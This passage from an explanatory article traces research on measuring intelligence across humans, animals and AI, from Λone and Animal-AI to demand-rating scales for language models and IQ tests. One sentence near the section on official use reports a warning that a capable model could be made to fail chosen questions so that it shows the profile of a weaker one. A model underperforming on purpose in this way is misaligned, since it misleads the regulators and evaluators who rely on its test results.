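A non-significant difference does not prove that the two were equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published F value, runs from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. To show equality, the team would have had to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as none and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Their conclusion does not depend on equality, however, because they had expected people to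 be far ahead, and the interval is evidence against a large human lead on this test, at least for people like the participants.

Some features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. The team chose the algorithm's two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions, in environments of the same general kind, while the people had only the instructions. The networks were also small enough for a table to work well. With nine cells, Good, Evil and the subject can be arranged in at most 648 ways, which a computer can easily store but are far too many for a person to memorise.

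A longer or harder test might not have helped the people. Some of them found the patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult, and Q-learning usually needs many steps to learn, so more time might have increased its lead. The test did not adapt to the subject, as the anytime test was supposed to. An adaptive version would have found the level at which each subject began to fail, which might have separated the subjects better than an average over seven fixed exercises.

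In their 2012 account, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues added that each exercise was independent of the others, so people had little chance to reuse what they had learned, which they are supposed to be good at. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject, so they could not be persuaded, deceived or taught. There was also no noise to confuse the algorithm. The team had kept the setup simple partly so that they could calculate its complexity.

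Rejecting a test because its result seems wrong is awkward when the formal approach was meant to avoid relying on intuitions about who is clever. If the test measured general intelligence, the team should have accepted the result. A better reading, in the program's own terms, is that the test measured a narrow ability, predicting a repeating pattern in a small network, and that people and Q-learning have about the same amount of it. The case for human superiority then rests on the many other tasks that people can do and Q-learning, with its table of expected rewards, can't. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, but admitted that the experiment could not settle this conclusively.

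The test had looked better when only programs took it. In another 2011 experiment, Q-learning's rewards fell with increasing difficulty, as expected, and its results differed reasonably from those of a random baseline. The C-test had also seemed to work among people. Neither result could show that humans and machines can be measured on the same scale, because each experiment tested only one kind of subject.

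### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues thought the main fault was how they had chosen environments, because a universal distribution almost never produces a world with other agents in it. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), they compared testing in such worlds to evaluating agents for life on Mars. They cited research in which chimpanzees and human children reasoned about space, quantities and causes similarly well, but the children were better at dealing with others. A test without social behaviour could therefore miss much of what distinguishes humans.

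Their alternative was the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, which gives more weight to environments full of agents that have done well among other agents. It starts with a basic environment μ and m agents, and multiplies their universal probabilities:

p(μ, π₁, …, πₘ) = 2^(−K(μ)) · 2^(−K(π₁)) · … · 2^(−K(πₘ))

The agents then interact. At each step an agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward R so far:

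d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

Here δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible average, 1, has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, and an agent with the worst, −1, has an 11 per cent chance. New agents replace the dead ones. Occasionally a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so an agent that has only specialised in one environment loses its advantage. The longer this continues, the more likely a subject entering the environment is to meet capable agents.

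Despite the name, there is no reproduction, inheritance or mutation. All the agents also have the same body, meaning the same possible actions and observations. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to separate the ability to adapt to others from the advantages of a particular body or habitat.

They admitted that the distribution is uncomputable and remains intractable even if Levin's Kt replaces K. The designer must also choose the number of agents, the number of steps and the chances of death and replacement, and each choice gives a different definition of intelligence. As a practical substitute, they proposed testing in stages. Agents that score well at one stage populate the environments for the next, while new agents replace those that score badly.

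This would make the test more social, but it would also bring back some of the dependence on a population that universal psychometrics was meant to remove. A subject's score at the fifth stage would depend on which agents had passed the first four, so two laboratories could compare results only if they used the same certified agents.

### Groups of agents, and children

The team then tested social behaviour directly. The anYnt project lists a 2012 paper by Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo on experiments in competition and cooperation. Dowe later worked with Nader Chmait and others on groups made up entirely of artificial agents, measuring how well a group does compared with its members working alone.

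Animal-AI, a project that included Hernández-Orallo but not Dowe, compared humans and machines more thoroughly. It puts a subject in a three-dimensional virtual arena with walls, ramps, movable blocks and coloured balls that serve as food. Its 300 tasks mostly imitate experiments on animals. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) that nematodes can solve some of the easier tests, while among animals only species such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest. In a competition that year, developers could train their programs with the same objects but could not see the tasks, so they had less opportunity to build in the answers, as Sanghi had done.

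In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They compared 52 children with 30 programs from the competition, after excluding children and programs that failed too many of the basic navigation tasks. On average, the children scored 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. The two best programs scored about 49 per cent, which put them at the 22nd percentile of the children.

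The results for individual tasks are more informative than the totals. Children and programs did about equally well at finding food and at choosing between visible rewards, but the children did significantly better on the other eight levels. The two best programs kept driving into a transparent barrier with food behind it. One of them, Trrrrr, got round a fence to reach food but failed when the food and the starting position were swapped, so it had apparently not learned a general way to get round obstacles.

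The children also had trouble with the interface. On average they did badly at two tasks that involved hooking food out of a danger zone, although infants can solve a physical version at around 42 weeks. The game had no action for pulling, and the hook was so large that a player could not see the whole scene at once. Performance was also related to experience with joystick-controlled games, but showed little sign of improving with age. Some of the children's failures were therefore due to difficulty operating the game, and an examiner who did not know what infants can do might have wrongly concluded that ten-year-olds cannot use a hook.

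Voudouris and colleagues gave the children twice as much time as the programs, to allow for slower reactions, and the children played at home without an experimenter. The developers had not disclosed their training methods, so the results do not establish what learning programs in general can do. A later article, *The Animal-AI Environment: A virtual laboratory for comparative cognition and artificial intelligence research*, reports tests of a newer learning algorithm, Dreamer-v3, which was trained on the tasks themselves. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in the 2019 competition, two places above a program that followed simple hand-written rules. More training or a better order of lessons might have improved its score.

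Animal-AI distinguished children from programs, whereas Λone had not distinguished adults from Q-learning. But Animal-AI's ten levels of difficulty are based on people's judgement, and Voudouris and colleagues call them somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric. They found that the children's scores fell steadily from level to level, while the programs' average scores showed no significant trend. A task that looks hard to a person may not be hard for a program, which was the reason for calculating difficulty instead of relying on people's judgement.

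None of these experiments tested a live animal. In 2011 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues named children and other apes as possible subjects for later work, but the experiments they described in 2012 involved only people and programs. Animal-AI has been used to test children, but its evidence about other species comes from the physical experiments that its tasks imitate. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that animals could eventually take the same tests with a joystick or a touchscreen, or in a real arena built to match the virtual one.

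## Measuring AI systems by ability since 2014

In 2014, evaluating an AI system usually meant giving it the task it was built for and counting how often it succeeded. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, contrasted this task-oriented approach with an ability-oriented one, which estimates properties of the system that should also show in tasks nobody has tried. The survey, which appeared in a 2017 journal issue, lists universal psychometrics among its keywords and cites the 2014 article and about a dozen other works that Dowe wrote or co-wrote.

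A chess program's designers mostly want to know how well it plays chess. A language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, is harder to evaluate because people use it for thousands of jobs. Hernández-Orallo argued for measuring abilities in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), which won a prize from the Association of American Publishers. Much of the later work starts from that book.

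### Capability and generality

Two subjects can have the same average score and very different agent response curves. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues, not including Dowe, published a way of separating how much a subject can do from how evenly it does it. If ψ(h) is the subject's success rate at difficulty h, then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

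Suppose subject A passes every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond it, while subject B passes half the tasks at every difficulty up to 8 and none beyond it. The area under each curve is 4, so they have equal capability. A's spread is 0, which makes its generality infinite. B's spread is 4 and its generality is 0.25, because it fails many easy tasks and passes some hard ones.

They applied the measure to humans, other animals and AI systems on several cognitive and perceptual tests. Some very specialised subjects had high capability, and some general ones had low capability. A subject's capability and generality scores don't depend on who else took the test, but both depend on how the examiner defines difficulty. "Generality" also has a narrow meaning here, since a pocket calculator that gets every sum right up to the size of its display would be highly general on a test of sums.

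### Rating the demands of a question

The largest application to language models came four years later. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks for the demands they place on whoever answers them. *Nature* published a version in April 2026. Hernández-Orallo is an author of both versions. Dowe is not an author of either, and the preprint cites none of his work. The paper derives from universal psychometrics through *The Measure of All Minds*. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from an earlier taxonomy, which they trace to specific tables and figures in the book that cover human psychometrics, animal cognition and AI.

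There are 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two, *volume* and *atypicality*, affect how hard a question is without requiring more of any ability. Ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing have more volume and are harder than one, though the arithmetic is the same. Atypicality matters because a model may get a familiar puzzle right by having memorised the answer. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options scores 75 per cent.

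Each demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. The language model GPT-4o receives the rubric and a question, reasons step by step and assigns the question a level. For example, in one puzzle Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

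To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 900 question-and-demand pairs, with three people rating each pair, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where 0.7 usually counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for applied science. The five raters had all co-written the paper, so the check shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people who know them well do, but outsiders might apply them differently.

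The ratings also showed that a set of civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several benchmarks on reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not separate a fairly good model from a very good one.

### From answers to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, including OpenAI's o1. For each model and each demand, they plotted the success rate against the demand level to get an agent response curve. A question about chemistry may also need difficult reasoning, so at each level they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being plotted. They fitted a smooth curve to the points and took the area under it as the model's ability, which is roughly the level at which the model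 would succeed half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62 per cent of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times in the test would lower its percentage to below 40, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change. Adding or removing other models would not change its ability either.

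The measured ability depends more on the choice of questions than this example suggests. A level 4 chemistry question may demand level 4 reasoning or hardly any, and both kinds stay in the sample. A collection with more questions that demand such reasoning could give the same model a lower chemistry score. There are also too few hard questions at the top of the scale. The best models still answered a fair share of level 5 questions correctly, so an ability above 5 is partly an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric to divide the 5+ questions into levels from 5 to 10+, and the need for it has become more urgent as models have improved.

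Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mainly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic and mathematics, as expected. They also did better at modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that ability.

### Predicting success on new questions

In principle, an examiner can predict a result by comparing a question's demand profile with the model's ability profile. If the question demands level 4 of an ability and the model has only level 2, the model will probably fail. Most of the published predictions, however, come from a separate classifier for each model. Zhou and colleagues trained it on the 19 ratings of each question and on whether the model had answered correctly. They compared it with two classifiers that used the question's text. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model.

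The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
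| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures, but training with them is much faster. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, it took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, against 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings do better on unfamiliar material, where the word summaries do slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities predicted from the ratings were also closer to the real success rates, with an average error on new benchmarks of about 4 percentage points, against 12 for the fine-tuned model.

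For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. GPT-4o was easier to predict partly because it rated the questions and because Zhou and colleagues had dropped those on which two automatic graders disagreed about its answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the *Nature* version, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions, so it is unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing. Any accuracy figure for GPT-4o should also be compared with 71 per cent, the share of questions it answered correctly, because a forecaster who always predicted success would be right that often.

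Six of the ratings were enough to predict almost as well as all 19, so the predictions alone are weak evidence for 18 separate abilities.

Other researchers have used the scales in new ways. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These need a different kind of scale because more is not always better. For example, an assistant can be too cautious as well as too reckless.

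### How much of the 2014 program remains

The strongest continuity with the 2014 work is that difficulty is a property of the question, which an examiner can measure without a sample of test-takers. Zhou and colleagues make this a main argument against using item response theory and factor analysis for AI, because the results of those methods shift whenever developers release new models. The earlier theory calculated difficulty from a search for solutions, whereas GPT-4o now rates it using rubrics written in English. The method therefore depends on how a particular model applies the rubrics, much as the earlier theory depended on a reference machine.

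The scales are also tied to humans, which the 2014 program had tried to avoid. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, so about one in a hundred should get a level 3 question right, and about one in ten thousand a level 5 question. The designers used this rule to make steps on different scales comparable. They based it on rates of educational attainment and did not test people to confirm it.

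Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make comparisons between AI and humans more reliable by using the whole world's population as the reference group. They start with questions that have known human results, including some from the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and the model estimates what the rate would be for everyone alive. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems score higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

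The method predicted a full sample's results well from those of a subgroup. Predicting the world population's results from those of schoolchildren is much harder, and nobody has the data to check those predictions. Romero and colleagues defend the human reference by pointing out that the metre and the temperature scales also began as conventions with familiar reference points. A fixed human reference avoids the volatility of a population of language models, but it makes the measurement depend on a population again.

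The range of subjects has also narrowed. The machine kingdom included animals, groups and hybrids, while the 2025 scales cover language models answering questions in text. Zhou and colleagues left out hearing and vision, and they acknowledge that the rubrics do not fully cover navigation or extend to robotics. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies the approach to jobs, adds that its profiles describe models in isolation. In practice, many models now work with external memory, planning software and other tools that can make up for their weaknesses, and these combinations are the kind of hybrid that motivated universal psychometrics.

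The method no longer uses algorithmic information theory, including program length, Levin's Kt and the universal distribution. The volume scale faintly resembles Kt because it rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for the question, but Levin's logarithm counted computing steps. Although the theory was hard to apply, it defined difficulty without relying on anyone's judgement. The rubrics depend on judgement, but people can apply them to thousands of ordinary exam questions.

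### Official use

Official bodies have so far drawn more on the researchers' expertise than on their formal theory. Hernández-Orallo wrote a chapter on which AI capabilities to test, and how, for the first volume of the OECD series *AI and the Future of Skills*. He also sits on the scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office.

In June 2025 the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, which has nine scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction and manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels leading up to full human ability. Like the general scales, the indicators describe AI by level of ability instead of by benchmark score, but unlike the general scales, they also cover robots. Experts place AI as a whole on each scale by weighing the available evidence, whereas Zhou and colleagues calculate a profile for each model from its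 answers. Hernández-Orallo's chapter is evidence that he contributed to the OECD's wider project, but not that the indicators derive from universal psychometrics.

If regulators adopt such scales, they will have to consider cheating. Zhou and colleagues warn that a developer could use the public rubrics to decide which questions a model should fail, giving a capable model the believable profile of a weaker one.

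### IQ tests for language models

Meanwhile, other researchers returned to the tests that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had called unsuitable for machines. In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, an IQ suite with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. The suite dates from 1996 and lets people score themselves. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that the smallest models scored the equivalent of an IQ between 89 and 110, and the largest between 111 and 131.

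The models' scores varied widely by type of question. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly and 53 per cent of the numerical ones. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none solved more than 20 per cent of the missing-number puzzles. These models are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

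The meaning of the total score is a more lasting problem. The objection from 2012 still applies, since a few kinds of puzzle may not indicate a program's wider abilities as they do a person's. An adult with an IQ of 120 can almost certainly count some overlapping shapes, but the norms that convert raw scores to IQs come from people, so they give no reason to expect the same of a model with the same total. The models' training data may also have included the puzzles or similar ones, since the suite had been in print for decades. In that case, a correct answer might reflect memory rather than the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

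Petrova also reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat got different IQ scores in its creative, precise and balanced modes, although all three ran on the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored 132 and the balanced mode scored lowest. Such differences in one person over a single afternoon would cast doubt on the test, but here the problem may be deciding whether the subject is the model alone or the model with its instructions.

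One possible defence is that language models, like people, tend to be good or bad at many tests together. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor behind models' scores, but in the title they leave open whether it indicates general intelligence or achievement (roughly, being able to work things out or having learned a lot). A correlation across models does not settle this, because a larger model trained on more text could do better on every test simply by having learned more. Another team had found three factors in a different set of models a few months earlier, and Zhou and colleagues cite the difference as evidence that such factors depend on which models are in the sample.

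Abdelkarim and colleagues acknowledge that IQ tests are limited as a measure of AI, but value them as a standard benchmark, with human scores for comparison, for tracking models over time. This use is reasonable if the test stays secret or the puzzles change, and if readers look at the section scores as well as the total. It assumes much less about the test than claiming that a model and a person with the same score are equally intelligent.

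Not everyone who defends psychometric methods defends using human tests on machines. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* accepts that such tests "often transfer poorly to non-human agents" and recommends rating the demands of existing AI benchmarks instead. Romero and colleagues also respond to the worry that what is hard for a person may be unrelated to what is hard for a machine. They cite research on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, where human and machine errors both rise with the same measures of difficulty. This agreement depends on finding a good measure. In Animal-AI, for example, the programs' scores did not follow the human-designed levels.

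The general scales' success on unfamiliar benchmarks supports the psychometric approach better than any IQ score does, because the ratings had to work on material that the classifier had never seen. It does not show whether a model that does well on "modelling other minds" is doing what a person does or reaching the same answers in another way. A more direct test would be to change one demand of a question while keeping the others fixed, and see whether the model's success changes as its profile predicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their method allows this kind of comparison, but the questions in their main results came from benchmarks that others had written for other purposes.
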